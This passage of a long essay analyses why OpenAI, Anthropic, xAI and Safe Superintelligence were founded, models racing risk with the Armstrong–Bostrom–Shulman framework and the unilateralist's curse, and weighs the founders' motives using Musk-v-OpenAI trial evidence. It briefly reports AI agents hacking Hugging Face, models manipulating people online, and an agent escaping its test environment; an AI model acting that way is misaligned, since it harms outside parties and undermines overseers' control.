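The case that distrust of Altman caused the split is strongest at the moment people left. Amodei and Sutskever each wrote at length, in private, that Altman deceived people. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The two men weren't allies, which makes it less likely that one persuaded the other. Amodei had made it a condition of staying that Sutskever not be in charge, and Sutskever remained at OpenAI for more than three years after Amodei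 left.

There is also good evidence for ambition as a motive. Amodei wanted recognition and a promotion, and his last terms for staying would have freed him from Altman's authority, which he could have wanted out of distrust of Altman or a desire for more power. Distrust has since become useful to his business. Anthropic's internal brand strategy is to be the "healthy alternative", and Amodei has likened competitors to tobacco companies. In June 2026 he said he was at peace with the two companies going their separate ways and that people would see who won in the market and in public opinion (Business Today, 2026), though his 75/25 memo might have led readers to expect a different test.

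Distrust explains why someone would leave a lab, but not why he would found another. Amodei could have gone to DeepMind, which he had once thought was similarly focused on safety, to a university, or to a nonprofit that did safety research without training large models. To start a frontier company, he also had to believe that the work would go better under his own group and that it could raise the money. Both beliefs were plausible after GPT-3, since his team knew as well as anyone how to make language models improve with scale. Strategy may therefore explain more than vanity does, because someone who sincerely thinks that scale will produce AGI within years, and that the present leaders are dishonest, could decide to build it himself without wanting fame.

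Musk is the clearest case of ambition, because he had sought control of OpenAI before he started a company he could control. Sutskever's motives are harder to judge. Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team with him, resigned the same week, complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and took a job at Anthropic. Sutskever could presumably have joined Anthropic too, unless the old quarrel with Amodei stood in the way. But he wanted a lab with no products, which Anthropic couldn't offer, and he was famous enough to raise a billion dollars within months, which few researchers could do.

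## Does the argument for building it first hold up?

Like OpenAI's founders in 2015, the founders of Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence each decided that a dangerous race would go better with one more lab in it. A careful new lab can lower the risk of disaster by winning, but it can also raise the risk by making the other labs hurry. Whether the founders were right depends on which effect is larger.

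### When another lab lowers the risk

Let *r* be the risk of disaster if one of the existing labs builds AGI first, and *q* the risk if the newcomer does. Let *p* be the newcomer's chance of being first, and *d* the risk that its entry adds through haste. If the newcomer stays out, the risk is *r*. If it enters, the risk is *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r* + *d*. Entry therefore helps only if:

**p(r − q) > d**

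Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20% if others win and 10% if the newcomer wins, and that the newcomer has a 30% chance of winning. Its entry then lowers the total risk from 20% to 17%, a benefit of 3 percentage points. If haste adds more than 3 points, the newcomer has made the world less safe, even though it is twice as safe as its rivals. The benefit is small because it depends on the newcomer winning, whereas haste affects every lab. If haste raised the risk at all the labs in the same proportion, an increase of about 18% would cancel the benefit.

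The result depends heavily on *q*, the number founders are worst placed to judge. If they believe their own risk is 10% but it is really 18%, the benefit falls from 3 points to 0.6.

Founders also can't choose *p* freely. A lab can improve its chance of winning by buying more computers and moving faster, but its rivals will respond, and *d* will rise. Sutskever was trying to raise *p* when he called for a large lead in hardware in 2017, but the released emails contain no estimate of how this would affect *d*.

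Besides starting a lab or staying out, the founders could also have spent the same money and talent on regulation, on safety research or on getting the existing labs to cooperate. If that had lowered the risk from 20% to 16%, it would have been better than entry, even if entry had added no haste. Altman had asked for regulation in his blog posts three months before he proposed the lab. The build-first argument's premise that nobody can stop AGI doesn't rule out regulation, because a law may make AGI safer without stopping it.

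The condition is only about disasters. Someone who expects great benefits from AGI will also see delay as a loss, and may accept some extra risk to have it sooner. In 2023 OpenAI gave two fundamental reasons for building AI despite the danger, and the first was that AI would lead to a much better world. That reason supports building AGI, but it doesn't suggest that doing so makes a disaster less likely.

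### How racing teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written two years before OpenAI began, models how much safety competing teams would give up. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

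Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a team with *e* = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams make things worse because each is less likely to win, and only the winner's precautions matter.

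If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks than stronger ones. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so it takes few precautions when that lead is small.

When *µ* = 2, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as differences in safety, and the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

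| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These percentages come from a very simple model and aren't predictions about real labs, but the comparisons between them are useful. Adding a third team to two hostile ones raises the risk by 11 to 33 percentage points. Halving the enmity among three teams cuts it by 21 to 33 points. So a third team that made everyone less hostile could lower the overall risk. For example, if teams know their own capabilities, the risk is 33% with two hostile teams and 25% with three that are half as hostile.

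This is the best argument for the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that got close to AGI. It also counts against the way OpenAI began, because Musk thought DeepMind wanted one mind to rule the world, and a person who believes this about a rival has an *e* close to 1.

Adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Armstrong and his co-authors still thought that encouraging teams to merge would usually help more than dividing them.

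The model omits the main claim of the build-first argument, because all its teams have the same values and differ only in capability. If one team cared more about safety for its own sake, the winner might be safer, but that team would also be less likely to win. The model also leaves out laws and customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome, so competition doesn't always reduce safety.

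Later work mostly supports the worry about haste. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If labs behave the same way, a newcomer that overtakes an established lab may make that lab less careful.

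*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in anyone's interest, arguing that it makes opponents more likely to race and that people overestimate what the winner gains. The usual case for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. But if racing makes opponents more likely to race, a lab that starts racing can't treat its rivals' speed as fixed, which is how Altman treated it in his first email to Musk.

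### The most optimistic group acts

Even people with no selfish motives can start too many risky projects. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each carry out a project alone. Each estimates the project's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the project is actually harmful, it will still happen if just one agent overestimates its value by enough.

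If each agent wrongly approves a harmful project with probability *p* (not the newcomer's chance of winning), the chance that at least one of *N* agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the errors in the agents' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then wrongly approves it about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and about 58% with five. The estimates are correct on average, but the project goes ahead whenever the highest one is above zero.

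One remedy is for the agents to share their information and reasoning. Another is for each to consider what it would mean to be the only one who wanted to act. A careful bidder at an auction similarly offers less than an item seems to be worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious agents should be when the project's true value averages zero and varies as much as their errors in estimating it. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but two agents should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1.

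Their historical examples include the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In the terms above, he had set *r* too high and *q* too low. Altman used the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" in his first email to Musk, but didn't mention Rotblat's second thoughts.

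The unilateralist's curse applies only partly to OpenAI's founding. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out, whereas the build-first argument relies on the claim that it does. But founders also have to estimate how much safer they would be than their rivals, and those who overestimate this are the most likely to start a lab, even if would-be founders' estimates are accurate on average.

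In 2015, the founders could also have consulted Yudkowsky, whose institute had given up its plan to build AI, and Bostrom, who had recommended collaboration before a race began. The founders knew Bostrom's book. Their best-documented reply to a serious critic is an email Sutskever wrote after the launch about Scott Alexander's essay. It dealt with openness, not whether OpenAI should exist.

Caution can also block good projects. A good project is more likely to start when several people are each able to start it, and a rule of waiting for agreement could prevent that. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a case for acting without society's consent. That case is weaker for a new AI lab than for a project whose mistakes can be undone, because closing the lab would not remove what it had published or make the competitors it had attracted stop.

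### Did OpenAI speed up the race?

Of the four quantities in the condition, the founders' chance of winning, *p*, was not negligible and turned out better than they feared. In January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. By the end of 2022 OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the most famous AI product in the world, and it is still one of the leading labs.

The difference between *r* and *q* is much harder to establish. The founders gave no evidence that Google would be more dangerous, and Amodei thought in 2017 that DeepMind took safety about as seriously as OpenAI did. More recent evidence suggests that differences between labs may be small. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models had manipulated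 people on the internet. Benton thought it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as the hack. He had left Anthropic two weeks earlier, so he had no obvious reason to play down its advantage.

GPT-3 provides more evidence about haste. OpenAI built this language model, about a hundred times the size of GPT-2, in 2020 and sold access to it through an API, which lets outside programmers use the model in their own software. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton wrote that this had led to much more focus on large language models and "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around them. He saw both advantages and disadvantages. He didn't think OpenAI had predicted this effect, but thought it would have been "challenging, but not impossible" to foresee.

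Since OpenAI's leaders had reviewed his draft, an admission that the company had increased competition is more credible than praise would have been. He has since disowned many of the post's opinions, but his views of OpenAI have become more negative, so he seems unlikely to think now that GPT-3 affected the race less than he wrote.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had a larger effect. Within five months Hassabis was talking about wartime. By May 2023, according to Fortune (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, was calling the race "a vicious circle". OpenAI had also trained many of the people who later competed with it. Much of Anthropic's leadership came from the team that built GPT-3, and OpenAI reportedly rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour about an Anthropic chatbot. *d* should include the haste caused by labs that split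 off from OpenAI, which makes it larger than the effect of OpenAI's own products.

There are also good reasons to think others would have scaled up language models without OpenAI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design the GPT models use, and published it in 2017. Several groups replicated GPT-2 within months, and others built larger models. Computing power was getting cheaper. A company with Google's money and researchers would surely have tried something as obvious as making its models bigger.

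But those groups had seen GPT-2 before they replicated it, so they show how easy it was to follow OpenAI, not that anyone else would have gone first. Anthropic's early chatbot is poor evidence too, because former OpenAI employees built it. Companies that could have scaled up earlier may have been unwilling to spend the money before someone else showed that scaling worked, or to release a chatbot that would embarrass them.

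OpenAI therefore probably affected when the race became intense more than whether it did. Nobody can say with any confidence whether the difference was one year or five. In the earlier example, OpenAI's entry brings a benefit of 3 points. If each extra year of preparation would have lowered the risk by 1 point, OpenAI's entry did more harm than good if it brought AGI forward by more than three years.

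An earlier start also gave people time to react. Bengio says ChatGPT made him take the danger seriously, and he was one of more than 1,000 experts who signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause. In 2023 OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI and regulate it. It also listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of releasing its models. So OpenAI accepted that *d* was greater than zero but thought the benefits were larger, and it published no estimate of either.

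### The case against OpenAI's founding

Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had planned to build a superhuman AI himself, became one of the harshest critics of OpenAI's founding. He has argued that researchers were beginning to cooperate on AI's dangers before the launch, and that Musk destroyed this by shifting the question to who would own AI. He thinks it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. If he is right, *q* in the condition is nearly equal to *r*, so a careful newcomer brings almost no benefit and any haste at all makes its entry a mistake.

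There had been some cooperation, such as the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. But signing a letter that calls for research requires very little of a company. No company had agreed to slow down, and it isn't clear that one would have. Some cooperation also continued after OpenAI's launch. For example, Amodei and Christiano wrote a safety paper with people from DeepMind. Yudkowsky is probably right that OpenAI's founding made an agreement harder, because it added a competitor whose founders distrusted the leader. But he may be overestimating how close an agreement was.

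His argument also depends on how difficult alignment is. A more careful lab makes no difference if alignment is so hard that every lab would fail, or so easy that every lab would succeed. The build-first argument works best if the difficulty is somewhere in between, so that a careful lab would solve the problem and a careless one wouldn't.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In an open letter that Transformer published on 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) asked safety-focused staff at the leading AI companies to resign. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. In it, he admitted to years of motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could go on with work he loved. He argued that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier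 to ship.

He described two versions of the build-first argument and rejected both. In one, America must reach self-improving AI before China. In the other, an American company must get there before the others because only it would use AI morally. He wrote that neither country and none of the companies was prepared to build AI safely. The second version is also weak because several companies make this claim about themselves, and at most one can be right.

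Bengio also quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which employees accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Such an employee applies the build-first argument to their own job, reasoning that someone will do the work anyway, so it should be someone careful.

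People who stay have several answers, one of which is that safety research needs the most capable models. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with such models, and that safety and capabilities often had to advance together. It added that safety should advance faster relative to capabilities than it had so far. The argument is plausible for many kinds of research, because nobody can study how a model evades its monitors until there is a model that can. But researchers don't always have to be employees to do such work. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and published an investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Outside evaluators usually depend on companies for access, though, and a company can give them less than its own staff have.

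Another answer is that a leading lab can influence policy and the rest of the industry. Altman and Amodei both addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, which they would have been very unlikely to do as critics without a company. Bengio also spoke, telling the Council that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race. He found Altman's and Amodei's speeches very similar to his own. Bengio has influence without running a frontier lab, but he earned it through decades of research that helped make modern AI possible, so most employees couldn't expect the same attention.

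Influence over other labs would be better evidence for this answer than speeches. A few groups copied OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and Amodei hopes that rivals will adopt Anthropic's practices so that they stop losing recruits. But such influence should count in favour of building at the frontier only if the other labs have to give something up to adopt a practice and were unlikely to adopt it anyway.

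The last answer is that departures would leave the field to careless people, which Bengio partly concedes. He wrote that there are "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. The condition for founding a lab also applies, with some changes, to an employee's choice of whether to leave. Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of building AGI first, and that losing its safety staff would raise the risk of disaster in that case from 10% to 14%. Their departure would add 1.2 percentage points to the total risk. Leaving would be worthwhile only if a slowdown at the lab, public pressure and the staff's work elsewhere together lowered the risk by more than that.

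The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one resignation differs from many. The company can usually replace one person who leaves, perhaps with someone who cares less. If hundreds leave together, it may have to stop some of its work, and politicians will notice. Bengio's appeal is therefore more convincing as a call for joint action than as advice to someone who would leave alone. But he asked each reader to decide individually, which makes it harder to bring about the joint departure that would do the most good.

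Bengio's alternative resembles OpenAI in 2015 in some ways. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build AI that is safe by design and won't scheme against people. It has no shareholders, and he wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He calls its work "our own race", a race to avoid losing control of AI. OpenAI's founders also promised safe AI from a nonprofit with no owners, and also hoped the best researchers would turn down better-paid jobs to join.

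The main difference is that LawZero is betting on an unusual technical design, while OpenAI's early case relied largely on its founders' intentions. LawZero is also less likely to add to the haste, because nobody expects it to take the lead soon. Critics doubt that it will finish in time, because the leading models are improving quickly and matching them costs so much. But LawZero could still lower the risk without finishing first if the leading companies adopted a safe design it had developed.

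### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed a way to make the race less dangerous. They wrote that people's control over the future was the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also credited competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, as Altman had argued publicly in 2015.

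Altman and Brockman's statement contains two principles, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The first is that AI labs should agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed people, though these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a lab should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold of capability. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same.

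This changes the build-first argument considerably. In May 2015 Altman gave as a reason to build AI that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing it. Now he was proposing that the labs agree on where to stop, at least for a time. If such an agreement is possible, a careful lab no longer has to choose between racing and letting someone worse win. OpenAI said shared rules were needed because cautious labs fall behind without them. It had temporarily halted work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", when one of its AI agents got out of a test environment that September.

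OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the idea a week earlier and published the company's own scores. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but labs could compare scores only if they used the same text and counted words the same way. Some dangerous improvements also may not lower perplexity, because further training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

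Another possible drawback of publishing the scores is that labs may take more risks. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams can't make agreements, hostile teams usually take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Public scores may therefore help once labs have agreed on limits, but may encourage racing if they haven't.

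The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. It does suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on the statement, Downes (2026) called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Downes is right if each lab decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. But the criticism is too harsh if someone outside the labs can refuse to let them pass a threshold, because the labs would still be constrained even if the limit could move.

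Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a technology he could slow down himself. Earlier the same day, Amodei had announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. So a lab can slow down a little without waiting for the others. Altman could answer that a long pause by one lab would mostly help its rivals. That is true if they carry on, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't set a provisional limit for itself and invite them to match it.

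An agreement among all the labs would also face the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when a plan needs everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic member can block it, even if all of them mean well. If five labs each independently had an 80% chance of accepting the limits, the chance that all five would accept would be about 33%. A government could improve those odds by making the limits compulsory. Altman wanted compulsory AI safety rules in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI.

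## Were the founders moved by the mission, by money or by power?

The build-first argument works only if the people making it would build AGI more safely than their rivals, so it matters why they wanted to build it. A founder who mostly wanted money or control would probably run a less careful laboratory than he expected to. The trial of Musk's lawsuit, which began in April 2026, added to the evidence about the founders' motives. Musk, Altman and Brockman testified, and Brockman had to explain passages from his private journal.

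### What each motive predicts

Someone moved mainly by the mission would likely turn down better-paid work that doesn't serve it, write privately about the danger of AGI and who can be trusted with it, and give up shares or a title if the mission required it. Someone moved by money would likely refuse offers that come without ownership, think privately about what their stake might be worth, and hold on to it. Someone who wants power would likely give up money more readily than control.

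Power is the hardest motive to distinguish from the mission. A person who accepts the build-first argument thinks the outcome depends on who is in charge, and he probably trusts himself more than anyone else, so he will want control for the mission's sake. Whether he will accept a rule that later takes control away is a better test of his motive than whether he wants control. A person who believes in the mission has a reason to accept the rule, because he knows he might change or be wrong.

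Motives can also be mixed, and they can change. A founder might have started a charity out of fear in 2015, realized in 2017 that AI could make him rich, and been unable to say by 2026 whether fear or money kept him working.

### Brockman's journal

In 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Tom's Hardware also quotes the lines just before it, in which Brockman wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick.

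News reports disagree about when Brockman wrote this. Fortune (2026) dates the entry to September 2017, citing the January 2026 order in which the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, quoted it. Atkins (2026), in *What Will Take Me To $1B?*, places it days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot* places it six days after Brockman told Musk he wanted to keep raising money for the nonprofit. If he said this at their meeting in early November, the entry would date from about the middle of that month. September is the better date because it comes from a court order that quotes the exhibit. The other reports could still be right about the sequence if Brockman also reassured Musk in September.

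The meaning of the line depends on when Brockman wrote it. For most of September the founders were negotiating over a company in which they would all own shares, and anyone in that position might wonder what his share would be worth. Brockman would have owned 11.01% under the proposed table of shareholdings, a stake worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9.1 billion, if later investors hadn't diluted it. The line looks worse if he wrote it after Musk ended the talks on 20 September and the founders went back to the nonprofit.

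It wasn't entirely a secret, though, since Brockman and Sutskever had admitted in their letter to Musk that money had influenced them.

OpenAI responded to Musk's use of the journal in January 2026 by publishing long passages from 6 November 2017. Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenAI didn't address the line about $1 billion. According to OpenAI, Musk was by November 2017 trying to persuade the others to merge OpenAI into Tesla. He had also asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to leave for some time.

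In the entry, Brockman ranked a benefit corporation with suitable control as their best option, followed by a nonprofit with plenty of money, and then leaving to start something of their own. He preferred even the nonprofit to Tesla.

Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's remark that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and became a company three months later, "then it was a lie". In context, Brockman was working out what he couldn't honestly promise, which is to his credit. But further on, he wrote that he expected a nasty fight over any conversion, and that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a company. He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk.

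OpenAI created a profit-making arm without Musk in 2019. It says in its defence that he had resigned by then and had encouraged the others to find their own way of raising billions. If he did encourage them, they weren't taking the nonprofit from him behind his back. But that doesn't change Brockman's own judgement that they hadn't been fully honest in 2017, which he had no reason to make up.

The published passages show several motives. Brockman wanted Musk gone, but he recorded that Sutskever felt it would be immoral to push him out. Brockman also enjoyed the rivalry, and wrote that if they raised the money, they would have shown Musk that "we can outperform him even at something he’s great at". He was pleased with "this great position of power" and worried that it could quickly disappear. Money comes up only as something the laboratory needed, but OpenAI chose which passages to publish.

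### "Secondary to the mission"

On 4 May 2026 Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). The company was valued at $852 billion, so he owned about 3.5% of it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked how such a fortune fitted with a nonprofit's mission. Brockman replied, "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He described the line about $1 billion as an expression of frustration, "not a plan".

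Brockman had been franker in his deposition, the sworn questioning before the trial. He connected the line with the prospect of a for-profit company, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). He also agreed that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motivation and said "it definitely mattered", as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026) reports.

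A secondary motive can still determine what someone does. If two legal structures seem equally good for the mission, a founder who also wants to be rich will choose the one that gives him shares. He may not notice that he judged the two equally good partly because he wanted the shares.

Brockman's fortune is weak evidence of his motives in 2017, because a founder who cared only about the mission would have become just as rich if he had accepted the same shares and kept them. What he was willing to give up is better evidence. In 2016 his base salary was $100,000 below that of some colleagues. In the September letter, he and Sutskever told Musk they were happy to give up equity and make themselves "easily firable" to work with him. This was partly a negotiating position, since they were trying to win Musk over, but it would have been risky to write if they didn't mean it.

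Other evidence is less flattering. In an email asking people for donations to the new laboratory, Brockman listed a $100,000 gift from himself, which he admitted in his deposition he never made. At the trial, Molo asked him why he hadn't donated most of his earnings to OpenAI's foundation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Giving back $29 billion would have left him with about $1 billion, the sum he had wondered about in 2017. He may still give most of his earnings away, but it is hard to point to a decision in which he gave up a large sum because the mission required it.

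Musk's side also contrasted Brockman's wealth with OpenAI's founding documents, The Information reported. The articles of incorporation from December 2015 state that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". That clause applies to the nonprofit, but Brockman's shares are in the business that the nonprofit controls, so the two may be legally compatible. A donor who read the clause in 2015 would still have been surprised to learn that a founder would make $30 billion.

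### Musk's gifts and his demands

Musk looks better than Brockman if they are judged by what they gave. He donated about $38 million and received no shares in return. In Brockman's notes of 6 November, Musk complains that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash, and that people named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing. The fundraising email had also listed $10 million from Altman, which Brockman doesn't believe Altman gave.

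But Musk gave far less than he had offered. In 2015 he promised to cover whatever part of a $1 billion commitment other donors didn't. He has since exaggerated his donations, putting them at about $100 million in a March 2023 tweet listed in a catalogue of trial exhibits on Hugging Face.

Elon Musk's private emails suggest that he really was afraid of DeepMind. In December 2016 he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI might not catch up, and he had little reason to exaggerate this to them. He added that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people there felt less urgency. So within a year of the launch, he saw the nonprofit as a means of beating DeepMind.

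Musk also put his own companies ahead of OpenAI at times. In June 2017 he hired Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI to work on Tesla's computer vision, and wrote that OpenAI's people were "gonna want to kill me". According to OpenAI, he had asked it earlier that year to send a team to help with Tesla's self-driving software, and Sutskever, Brockman and two others spent significant time on the work. In October he told a Neuralink executive that he had no problem with Neuralink recruiting OpenAI's staff.

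OpenAI's lawyer confronted Musk with some of this at the trial. *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026) reports that he answered, "I believe it's a free world." People should be able to change jobs, but if Musk thought OpenAI was the best protection against DeepMind, it was odd of him to take one of OpenAI's researchers to work on cars.

Musk may also have used his donations as leverage. In August 2017, as the negotiations over a company began, his adviser Jared Birchall told him that he had held off on the usual quarterly gift of $5 million and asked whether to keep withholding it, according to Field. Musk said yes. But he may simply not have wanted to give to a charity that was about to become a business.

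The strongest evidence about Musk's motives is that he ended the talks rather than accept a firm limit on his control. The other founders had accepted his owning most of the company, so he could probably have kept a very large stake by agreeing to the limit. According to Bloomberg, Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect. A founder who wanted control only for the sake of the mission should have been willing to sign.

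Altman was a defendant, so his word isn't enough by itself. But the board rules Musk proposed would also have made it hard for anyone to end Musk's majority. Musk may have believed that AGI would be safer with him than with Altman. If so, he wanted power because of the mission, but the other founders had just as much reason to refuse.

Merging OpenAI into Tesla would also have given Musk control. Tesla is a profit-making company with outside shareholders, so he can't have objected in principle to such a company building AGI. He later founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI and now belongs to SpaceX.

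In February 2025 a group led by xAI offered $97.375 billion for all the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. A week earlier, Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whether he would consider bidding for OpenAI's intellectual property "with me and some others". A high bid could have helped the nonprofit by making it harder for OpenAI to transfer those assets to investors cheaply. If accepted, it would also have given Musk and his partners control of OpenAI, which Musk had failed to get in 2017.

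Musk asked for any damages from the lawsuit, up to $134 billion, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Fortune (2026). He therefore probably didn't sue for the money. But he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit research organisation, which would have badly damaged a competitor of xAI.

### Altman's interests

There is less evidence that money motivated Altman. He told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. He could still have had other financial interests, such as stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. But if he had mainly wanted to get rich, he would surely have asked for shares, and Brockman's became worth nearly $30 billion.

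Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017 also record Altman telling his partners in private that he cared most about "optimum output" and that his views about the legal form were "weakly held". He wanted Musk to stay on the board if possible. He said that if Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be happy in a nonprofit, they should work out how to set up the benefit corporation. Less than seven weeks earlier, he had told Musk that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

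Altman may have thought that the work mattered more than the structure. Someone who mainly wanted to run OpenAI might have said the same, because he needed to keep both men. Going without shares while keeping the top job is what one would expect from either a person who wants power or a believer who thinks he is the best person for the job.

*OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI. He told the jurors he hadn't been comfortable with Musk's idea of passing control to his children. But opposing someone else's control didn't require Altman to give up anything. When OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023, he had to decide whether to accept a limit on his own control.

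Molo spent part of his cross-examination on Altman's honesty. Asked if he was trustworthy, Altman said, "I believe so." Asked if he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times when he hadn't. He acknowledged hearing people say that business associates had called him a liar. An honest or a dishonest witness might have given all these answers.

### The need for capital

OpenAI answers the charge of greed by saying that the mission required more money than a charity could raise. It says its work on the video game Dota in 2017 showed that it would need far more computing power than it had expected. The founders came to think they would eventually need about $10 billion. If the $38 million Musk gave was 70% of all donations, OpenAI's donors had provided about $54 million in total, or roughly 0.5% of the $10 billion.

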